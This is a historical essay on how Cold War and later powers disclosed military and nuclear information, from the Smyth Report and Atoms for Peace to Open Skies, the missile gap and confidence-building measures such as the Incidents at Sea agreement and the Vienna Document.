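The time the report saved is much harder to estimate. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies saved the Soviets about two years, but there is no comparable figure for the report. Gordin thinks the Soviets got so much from public information that they would have needed only a little longer without spies. Smyth doubted that either source mattered much compared with the knowledge that a bomb was possible. He pointed out that the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb very quickly even though the United States had released no official information about it. That comparison is weakened by the fact that the Soviets already had an experienced bomb programme by then.

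The Soviet shortage of uranium probably limited how much time the Smyth Report saved. Harold Agnew, a Manhattan Project physicist who later directed Los Alamos, says in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the Soviets' main problem was industrial. They had to obtain uranium and graphite and build reactors, and finding a store of uranium oxide in Germany saved them about a year. The report may have helped the Soviets choose their plants sooner and avoid some dead ends, but it seems unlikely to have saved them more than a year beyond what their spies had saved.

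The report also reached many countries besides the Soviet Union. Princeton University Press published its edition in September, and the 60,000 copies sold out on the first day, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. Translations followed in French, German, Italian, Japanese and many other languages.

### The sentence that disappeared

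In the first printing, in August, Smyth wrote that an unforeseen "poisoning effect" had almost stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from working. As a reactor runs, it produces xenon, a gas that absorbs the neutrons needed to keep the chain reaction going. The first large Hanford reactor had shut down soon after starting in 1944, and engineers got it running again by loading fuel into spare channels. Groves had considered Smyth's sentence about the effect a borderline case. He allowed it in the August printing, then had it removed from the Princeton edition.

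In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation with the originals. The translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their text included, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report very closely, and that the Americans had to assume the Soviets knew about the problem. The official British edition had also kept the sentence, so the translators might have found it there.

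The deletion probably made the sentence more interesting, because anyone who compared the two printings could see which of the many engineering difficulties the censors wanted to hide. The Shepherd Express review of Gordin's book on the end of the American monopoly quotes his remark that knowing you are not supposed to know something can be "as valuable as knowing what it is". But the sentence did not name xenon or explain how to solve the problem, and it is unclear whether it saved Soviet engineers any time.

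### What Atoms for Peace gave away

Eisenhower thought the Smyth Report had revealed too much. Shortly before he became president, he complained that it had given the exact locations of the plants. But in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, less than a year into his presidency, he proposed sharing far more. He said that the United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests and that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. He then proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation.

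This would have been a weak signal of goodwill even if the Soviets had accepted. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days later that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. In his Carnegie Council talk, Gordin described the programme as partly an attempt to prevent proliferation, on the theory that countries with cheap reactors and foreign inspectors would not build bombs in secret. But he thinks Eisenhower's main aim was to distract attention from a huge increase in nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than a large army. Gordin also thinks Eisenhower sincerely believed in the benefits of atomic energy.

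The shared stock of nuclear material stayed small. Most help came through bilateral agreements after Congress loosened the law in 1954. The United States supplied research reactors, enriched uranium to fuel them, and training for foreign scientists.

In August 1955, scientists from more than seventy countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Americans declassified much of their reactor science for it and brought a working reactor. Some papers covered the chemistry of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, a step that every plutonium bomb requires. The Soviets presented their own work, including an account of their first nuclear power station. Each side could check some of what it heard, because laboratories in different countries had secretly measured how uranium and plutonium react with neutrons, and their results agreed. Neither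 side could use such measurements to check what the other intended to do with its bombs.

### From a Canadian reactor to an Indian explosion

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the Geneva conference. At about the same time, Canada agreed to supply India with a large research reactor, and the United States agreed to provide the heavy water it needed. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. The reactor, called CIRUS after the countries involved, started up near Bombay in 1960. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes but did not have to accept international inspections.

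CIRUS was well suited to making plutonium for weapons, and it ran on natural uranium, so India could make its fuel at home. In 1964 India finished a plant nearby to extract the plutonium, using a chemical process the Americans had declassified. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS in the Rajasthan desert. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main supplier countries began working out common limits on exports.

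India had talented physicists and, after China's first nuclear test in 1964, a strong reason to want a bomb. It might well have built one without foreign help, but almost certainly more slowly. The published chemistry made the extraction plant easier to build, but without a reactor India would have had no plutonium to extract. Handing over the reactor therefore seems to have done more harm than publishing the method. Eisenhower had been addressing the rival Soviet Union, but the country that gained a nuclear explosive was a third party.

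### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries over time, accounting for differences such as wealth and security threats, and found that those that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. Even training and research reactors, which many people consider harmless, raised the risk.

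Fuhrmann also found that nearly 80% of the countries that started weapons programmes had already received civilian help. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such help was available. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than the comparison between countries, because so many countries had signed cooperation agreements by the 1960s that most new weapons programmes would have followed one even if the help had made no difference. But the comparison relies on only about twenty weapons programmes, so a few doubtful cases could change the result.

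Christoph Bluth disputed the finding in a 2010 exchange with Fuhrmann, arguing that countries seek bombs for security, not because of civilian cooperation. A government that already wants a bomb may also sign civilian agreements to get the technology, which would make the cooperation look like a cause. Matthew Kroenig blames a narrower group of transfers, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In a 2017 study, Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

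Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied agreements. A country may get reactors and training from abroad and then decide that a bomb is not worth losing its fuel supply. India's agreement for CIRUS created few such obstacles. The evidence suggests that civilian help increases a country's ability to build a bomb, but it remains uncertain how often that help changes the decision to build one.

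### Did Moscow trust the Americans more?

Neither disclosure seems to have won much trust. The crash programme that Stalin ordered after Hiroshima went ahead regardless of the Smyth Report, and he told Kurchatov to "ask for whatever you like", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Soviets published the Smyth Report but made no similar disclosure in return. They kept quiet about their first bomb test in August 1949, and Truman announced it after American aircraft had collected radioactive dust.

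Atoms for Peace brought a little more cooperation. The Soviet government first wanted all sides to promise never to use nuclear weapons. In 1954 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reasonably warned his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that power reactors would spread material for bombs. Gordin says Eisenhower's initiative upset the Soviets, who launched a similar one in response. In 1955 they offered nuclear help to China and several eastern European allies, so the two sides were now competing to give the technology away. But Soviet scientists came to Geneva, and the Soviet Union became a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

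This cooperation did not extend to weapons. The American arsenal grew from about a thousand warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal grew quickly too.

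## Open Skies and the missile gap

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviets could make "all the pictures you choose" and take them home to study, according to his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955).

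Eisenhower admitted in the same speech that he knew of no way to be certain that a country had given up its nuclear weapons. But regular photographic flights might reveal preparations for a surprise attack, because an air force has to ready its bombers, fuel and crews first. The exchange would have revealed the location and size of each country's forces, but not how to build a nuclear weapon. It was also a negotiated disclosure, since the United States would open up only if the Soviet Union did, and it was far narrower than the open world Bohr had called for in 1950.

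### What Eisenhower's advisers expected

The idea came from a panel of experts that met in June at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. According to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, five senior advisers recommended it to the president on 19 July. They kept it secret from most of the American delegation and gave the British and French only hints.

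Dulles explained the plan to Washington in a cable drafted the day before the speech, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955). He thought the offer might look spectacular and weaken the propaganda value of the Soviet slogan "ban the bomb". He also said military advisers agreed that the United States would learn more from the flights than the Soviet Union would. They were probably right because, as with Bohr's open world, the Soviet Union had more secrets to give up. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was enthusiastic. Dulles wanted the proposal to seem spontaneous, so he warned Washington not to reveal that the president had planned it.

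Eisenhower may still have meant what he said. A week later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as a propaganda stunt, and Eisenhower said its purpose was to end the possibility of a massive surprise attack. He had told Khrushchev that he would accept the Soviet inspection plan, which relied on posts at places such as ports and railway junctions, if the Soviets would accept his. But the offer was a weak signal of goodwill, because a hostile United States would also have gladly traded photographs of its own territory for photographs of Soviet bomber bases.

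### Khrushchev's answer

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired the meeting and responded politely. At the buffet afterwards Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, who had more power, rejected the idea. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), by Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, describes the reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would only help each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave all the weapons in place. He wanted to reduce armaments instead. Eisenhower then told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, whom he knew from the war, that Zhukov would surely have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime, but that gave them little reason to hand such photographs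 to a likely enemy in advance.

The Soviet Union was weaker than it looked, which gave Khrushchev another reason to refuse, though he could hardly tell Eisenhower so. At a Moscow air show that month, by most accounts, a few new long-range bombers flew past the foreign attachés, circled out of sight and flew past again. Americans began to worry about a "bomber gap". Photographs of the airfields would have shown how few bombers there were and where to hit them.

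Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have built a general theory around this problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle: an arms race costs both sides money that an agreement could save, and with enough inspection neither side would need to trust the other. In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it. The first state keeps an agreement only if the likely punishment for cheating outweighs the likely gain. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is:

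(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding a race, G is what the cheat would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is then 3, and the left side reaches 3 when τ is about 22%, so monitoring needs at least that chance of catching a cheat in each period. If the new weapon is twice as valuable, so that G is 80, the minimum chance rises to about 67%.

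There is also a maximum level of monitoring that the watched state can safely allow, because an aircraft looking for forbidden bombers also photographs radar stations, runways and empty hangars. If the watching state learns enough, it may do better by attacking or building more weapons than by keeping the agreement. Suppose the watched state decides it can safely allow monitoring that catches cheating at most 15% of the time. If the minimum is 22%, no agreement can work, even though both states would prefer one to a race. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Without it, some level of inspection in their model would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

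Weak and secretive states have the most to lose from inspection. Coe and Vaynman quote British officials who opposed inspections between the world wars because some of Britain's military stocks had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s partly because the office that had hidden his weapons programmes also protected him from assassination. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had forbidden weapons, but he did not. A refusal to be inspected is therefore poor evidence of aggressive plans.

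The theory explains much of what Khrushchev did, but Coe and Vaynman study inspection that verifies a limit on weapons, and Eisenhower's offer contained no limit. Accepting it would have exposed Khrushchev to the risks of inspection without any cut in American bombers to offset them. The historical evidence for the theory is good but uneven. Coe and Vaynman quote American and British officials weighing the trade-off in private, but for the early Cold War they have few internal Soviet records and rely on occasional public statements.

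### Looking without permission

Eisenhower had already approved a spy plane, the U-2, that could cross the Soviet Union without Khrushchev's consent because it flew above the reach of Soviet fighters. The flights began in July 1956, and in August 1957 a U-2 photographed a new missile range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The Soviets announced that month that they had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October they used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

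Americans now feared a "missile gap". In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned that American missiles would soon lag dangerously behind Soviet ones, with the worst years probably from 1960 to 1964. Khrushchev encouraged such fears. In February 1959 he announced that Soviet factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed him, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode.

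The U-2 could not settle whether the Soviets had a large missile force. To rule one out, analysts needed pictures of almost every place that could hide missiles. The U-2 had photographed the test range but missed most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed them. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In the spring of 1960 a small working group reported that the only operational site it could find was the test range itself, but the official estimate barely changed.

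On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, which ended the overflights. In August the first fully successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were blurry, but as later satellites covered more of the country, suspected missile sites turned out to be empty or barely begun. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

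The estimates then fell quickly. The forecasts made in 1960 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an internal memorandum. The later figures come from a September 1961 memorandum in the State Department's published records and from the intelligence estimate that followed it, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
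|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | Not given here |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

Even the September estimate was too high. The true number of Soviet launchers is usually put at four, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, or about six with the pads at the test range. The first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that the government had chosen to deploy very few and wait for a better one. The United States had dozens of ICBMs by then, and Bird and Bird think it had probably been ahead since 1959.

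The Air Force, which would have received most of the money for new missiles, consistently gave the highest figures. Soviet secrecy also made high guesses hard to disprove, and Khrushchev's boasts made them believable. After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. The bluff won Khrushchev some prestige, but it helped produce a larger American arsenal pointed at him. On this point the missile gap supports the case for openness, since honest Soviet figures might have weakened the argument for some of those programmes.

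Accurate information did not stop the American build-up, however. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), the former deputy secretary of defense recalls that the Air Force first wanted several thousand of its new Minuteman missiles and later asked for two thousand. The administration agreed to a thousand and built them, even though the missile gap that had made them seem urgent had turned out to favour the United States.

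### Telling Moscow that the bluff had failed

Roswell Gilpatric made the new assessment public on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. President Kennedy read the text in advance, his national security adviser wrote parts of it, and the secretary of state made changes. Gilpatric later said the speech was meant to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was ready for any threat to Berlin, where the East Germans had put up the Wall in August. He said it was also meant to persuade America's allies to strengthen their conventional forces so that NATO would depend less on nuclear weapons.

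Gilpatric listed what the United States had, including 600 heavy bombers, dozens of ICBMs and six submarines carrying 96 missiles. He said that even after a surprise attack the country could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. A news report reproduced by Realtime1960s as *Kennedy spokesman: anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* quotes him saying that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value. Time's *Our Real Strength* called the speech the administration's sternest warning yet to Russia.

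The speech disclosed the level of American forces but not how to build anything. It gave no proof, but Khrushchev could judge its main claim, that the United States was ahead, because he knew how few missiles he had. If the Americans were confident of their lead, they had presumably learned this too. The disclosure did the United States little harm beyond hinting at how good its intelligence was.

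The speech does not seem to have calmed the dispute over Berlin. Khrushchev had dropped his year-end deadline for a German peace treaty on 17 October, four days before the speech, so the speech cannot have caused that retreat. Two days after it, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a party congress in Moscow that American threats did not frighten his country. By the end of the week American and Soviet tanks were facing each other in the middle of Berlin, though they withdrew without firing.

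### Did the speech lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In the spring of 1962, about seven months after the speech, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some historians see a connection. Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, later argued that the Soviets had always known they were behind, and must have been alarmed to learn that the Americans knew it too. While American officials believed in the gap, four missiles could give Khrushchev some of the leverage of two hundred. Once they stopped believing in it, he urgently needed real missiles within range of the United States.

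The September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300. Most were within range of Europe, but their missiles could not reach the mainland United States from Soviet soil. Such missiles could hit Washington from Cuba. The Soviets planned to install 40 launchers there for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles they could fire at American cities.

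But Khrushchev would have had this reason without the speech. His shortage of ICBMs was real, and development was going badly. According to a 1963 estimate in the State Department's records, the Soviet programme was interrupted, mainly by technical problems with the two new missiles, and 1962 was "a year of reappraisal". The estimate also says that the Soviets had started work before December 1961 on all 18 ICBM complexes known when it was written. If Gilpatric's speech had provoked a rush to build ICBMs in the Soviet Union, new complexes should have appeared in 1962. A pause in building is as consistent with the technical explanation as with the idea that Khrushchev was looking for a shortcut.

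Khrushchev, however, said in his memoirs that he sent the missiles mainly to protect Cuba. He had reason to fear for Cuba, since the United States had sponsored an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was running a secret campaign to overthrow Fidel Castro. He added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey, which became operational in 1962. In another interview for the same television series, WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric called the missiles in Cuba an important tactical step that would complicate American policy on NATO and Berlin, though not a major strategic move.

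The speech probably made the Cuban plan somewhat more attractive, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Cuba needed defending and the Soviet Union needed missiles regardless of what Gilpatric said. Even without the speech, Khrushchev might have learned within months that his bluff had failed, because the new estimates were circulating in Washington and officials were briefing allies. The tone of the speech may have mattered most. Gilpatric humiliated Khrushchev in public during a crisis and offered him nothing. A private message with a proposal to limit missiles would have conveyed the same facts less provocatively, but it would have done less to impress NATO.

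The case is therefore a warning about disclosing a large lead, but it provides little evidence about disclosure meant to reassure. In March 1963 American analysts wrote in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that the Soviets were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority", but they saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the United States in numbers. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The defeat in Cuba probably contributed more to that buildup than the speech did.

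Satellites helped make the first limits on this competition possible. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 because each side still needed inspectors to check the other. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two governments signed the SALT I agreements without inspections. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites when those were checking compliance. Khrushchev had refused to allow surveillance flights in 1955, but his successors accepted surveillance by satellite, which they had no good way to stop.

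### The Open Skies Treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in May 1989 as a test of the new Soviet openness, this time including the allies on both sides. The talks dragged on because Soviet negotiators still wanted tight limits on what foreign aircraft could photograph. Members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up. It did not take effect until 2002, because Russia and Belarus were slow to ratify it. According to the New Books Network's page on *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman finds that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as new leadership or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. The timing of the signing fits that argument.

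The Open Skies Treaty's rules kept inspection between Coe and Vaynman's minimum and maximum. Each country had to accept a fixed number of flights a year and could make no more than it accepted. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for countries such as Germany and Ukraine, and two for Portugal. A visiting team gave at least 72 hours' notice before arriving and then submitted a flight plan. Officials from the host country flew with the team. The host could not close an area merely because it was secret, but it had time to move or cover anything small.

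The treaty also limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to study a vehicle's equipment. Both countries received the pictures, and any other member could buy a copy. Several governments could therefore look at the same picture and discuss it openly, which they often could not do with secret satellite photographs.

The United States and Russia had excellent satellites and learned relatively little from the flights. Most other members had no spy satellites, so the treaty gave them evidence that did not depend on American claims. In 2014, members flew over Ukraine and nearby parts of Russia as Russian troops gathered near the border. In December 2018, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, an American aircraft carrying observers from several allied countries made a special flight over Ukraine to show support.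 By 2020 the members had carried out more than 1,500 flights. The flights revealed no preparations for a surprise attack. Nobody can say how much fear they prevented, because several governments could watch by other means.

The disputes concerned places where Russia had the most to hide or wanted to make a political point. From 2014, Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also refused flights within ten kilometres of the border between Russia and two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognised as independent states. In 2019 it stopped a flight over a large military exercise. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska.

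The Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and did so in November. Besides Russian violations of the treaty, it complained that Russia was using the flights to photograph American infrastructure that Russia might attack in a war. Khrushchev had made much the same objection in 1955, but it was weaker in 2020 because Russian satellites could already photograph those sites. Many European governments regretted the American decision and stayed in the treaty.

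Russia then worried that these governments would pass pictures of its territory to Washington while American territory stayed closed. It asked them for written promises not to do so, but they did not give the assurances it wanted. Putin signed the bill to withdraw in June 2021 (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*), and Russia left that December. The treaty stayed in force among the remaining 32 members, but they could no longer use it to fly over Russia, which most of them had joined the treaty to watch.

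## Military confidence-building measures since 1972

Confidence-building measures make military activity more predictable without limiting forces. Open Skies flights are one kind, but most are more modest, such as a warning before a missile test or a rule against rehearsing attacks on another country's ships. Governments have used them continuously since the early 1970s. Nearly all are negotiated, so they are only indirect evidence about unilateral disclosure. The closest example of unilateral disclosure came in 2010, when the United States published the size of its nuclear stockpile.

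### Rules for two navies

In the 1960s American and Soviet sailors often harassed each other. In 1967 ships of the two navies collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The collisions did little damage, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that captains' instructions should cover the use of weapons. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) quotes Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet naval commander, as replying that it was "not hard to imagine" what might happen if warships began shooting when they collided. In 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed off Norway while flying low past an American aircraft carrier, and everyone on the plane died.

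The Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov and the American navy secretary, John Warner, signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It bans mock attacks and shining lights at a ship's bridge, and it requires ships watching others to keep a safe distance. Each navy must also warn sailors and pilots three to five days before doing anything dangerous on the high seas, and meet the other navy every year to discuss problems. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of missile-launch notices, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) point out that these warnings mark off a stretch of sea for a set time without explaining the danger. Each navy therefore learns about the other's activity but almost nothing about its capabilities.

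Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. The agreement cannot be credited with the whole drop, because the United States withdrew from Vietnam and détente, the easing of Cold War tension, reached its high point in the same two years. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, takes the figures from another author and does not explain what counted as an incident.

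The 1980s provide better evidence, because the agreement kept working even though relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American navy complained of eight incidents involving a ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises. Its chief considered postponing the annual meeting, but a legal adviser argued that the meeting was the place to complain. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the Americans went to Moscow but skipped the more lavish entertainment, and how their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 John Lehman, the navy secretary, said that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them. The Americans had in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

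It helped that the meetings were private. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler describes how American officers stamped papers for the meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY." An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish the pilot, which an admiral would find much harder to say in public.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is better at preventing accidents than deliberate confrontations. In 1988 two Soviet warships, acting on orders, bumped two American ships that had entered Soviet waters in the Black Sea. Admirals from the two navies discussed the collision frankly four months later, and Griffiths credits their talks with helping the two governments settle the underlying dispute in 1989. In April 2016 a Russian jet passed about 30 feet from an American destroyer in the Baltic, and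 two months later the two countries reaffirmed the agreement, according to Stars and Stripes (2016).

### From voluntary notice to inspection on land

On land, governments feared that an exercise might turn into an invasion. Moving 50,000 troops to a border for training looks much like moving them there for war, and Soviet forces had held exercises around Czechoslovakia before invading it in 1968. The 35 countries that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 promised to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional, and the Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

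The results were limited. In an article for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, the retired German colonel Wolfgang Richter counts 72 large manoeuvres that governments announced between 1975 and 1986. Observers attended 47 of them, under tight restrictions. In 1981, while the Polish government was struggling with the Solidarity trade union, the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise nearby but left out the number of troops, and other governments had no right to go and count them.

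Goodwill was too weak a basis for notifying other countries of military exercises because a false or incomplete notice carried no penalty. After Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil, the Stockholm Document of 1986 made notice compulsory and let other countries check it. A country with doubts could demand an inspection, get an answer within 24 hours, and have its inspectors there within 36. Governments also had to publish a calendar of the next year's exercises every November. They could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was on the calendar, and exercises with more than 75,000 needed about two years' notice.

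The Vienna Document, which governments first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, added a yearly exchange of data. Each country reports how it has organised its forces, where its units are, and how many troops and major weapons they have. Unlike notice of an exercise, which reveals only a plan, these reports reveal the level of a country's forces. Other countries can visit units to check the figures.

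| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires observers | None | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a country must accept each year | None | 3 | 3, plus up to 15 visits to check data |

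Suppose Sudria sees 20,000 of Norland's troops moving towards the border. If Norland listed the exercise in the calendar it shared last November, Sudria can send its observers and leave its own army in barracks. If not, Sudria has reason to worry weeks before Norland could be ready to attack. A government planning a surprise attack must either break the notification rules early or keep each exercise too small to report.

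Armies soon began to train just below the reporting limits. The Czechoslovak military journal Vojenské rozhledy (1988) complained that the number of exercises large enough to report had fallen from 30 to 17 since 1986. It accused NATO countries of shrinking exercises to avoid the rules, citing West German divisions that trained with 10,000 to 12,000 troops instead of more than 13,000. A Warsaw Pact journal had a motive to make this complaint, and smaller exercises are also less threatening, so the rule may have done some good. But a country planning an attack could also have avoided reporting its exercises by keeping them below the limits.

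### How Russia used the loopholes

In July 2008 Russia held an exercise in the North Caucasus, next to Georgia, and said it involved about 8,000 troops, just under the limit of 9,000. Some of the units stayed near the border after the exercise ended, and Russian forces entered Georgia a few days later.

A bigger loophole covers snap exercises, which commanders order without warning their own troops. A government does not have to announce these until they begin, and it can keep observers away if they last no more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise involving 150,000 troops in its western and central regions. The next day Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. Russia has also reported large operations as several smaller exercises. For a joint exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus reported 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have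 required observers, while Western estimates of the whole operation were several times higher.

In February 2022 Ukraine used a Vienna Document procedure to ask Russia to explain the troops around Ukraine's borders, and Russia did not answer. Russian forces were also in Belarus for an exercise that was supposedly too small to report. It was due to end on 20 February, but Russia and Belarus extended it, and on 24 February some of those forces invaded Ukraine. Russia's silence was a warning sign, but it added little to what American satellites had already shown. By early 2023 Russia had stopped supplying its yearly data under the Vienna Document.

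The measures could not stop a government that had decided on war. After years of Russian exercises that were officially too small to report, Russia's neighbours had also learned that the numbers might be false, so a Russian notice could hardly reassure anyone.

### Do the measures create trust or follow it?

Relations got worse after 1975, which suggests that promises of notice did not create trust. The Helsinki measures stayed weak for a decade, and Richter argues that governments could strengthen them only once they had agreed on détente. He also says that in 1987, when the two sides first observed each other's exercises under the Stockholm rules, contact between their officers helped to build trust. But Gorbachev's reforms were already changing relations by then. Even the Incidents at Sea agreement came out of a summit that Nixon and Brezhnev both wanted to succeed.

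The benefits of such agreements are easy to overstate, because countries tend to sign them when relations are already improving. The stronger case for them is that a narrow measure, once in place, can outlast the better relations that produced it and keep preventing accidents. The 1980 naval meeting supports this, as do missile-launch notices. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A 1989 agreement added 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year.

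Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption to the launch notices since they began. More ambitious schemes did much worse. In 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers would share early-warning data around the clock, but disputes over missile defence, money and legal liability prevented it from opening.

A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch, but nobody had told the operators.

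### Why the American arrangements with China are weaker

The United States and China have several arrangements that borrow from the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. The oldest, from 1998, only requires them to hold meetings. It did not help in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Rules from 2014 and 2015 cover much the same behaviour as the 1972 agreement but are not binding, and China refuses to apply them in waters where it claims sovereignty, including much of the South China Sea, where many of the encounters happen.

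Naval rules also don't cover many of the ships involved. When five Chinese vessels obstructed an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable, in March 2009, only one belonged to the navy. Two were patrol vessels from civilian agencies, and two were cargo ships. Pedrozo cited this in arguing against negotiating a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. He also worried that such an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and help it win a larger budget. China objects that an agreement would imply that the two countries are enemies.

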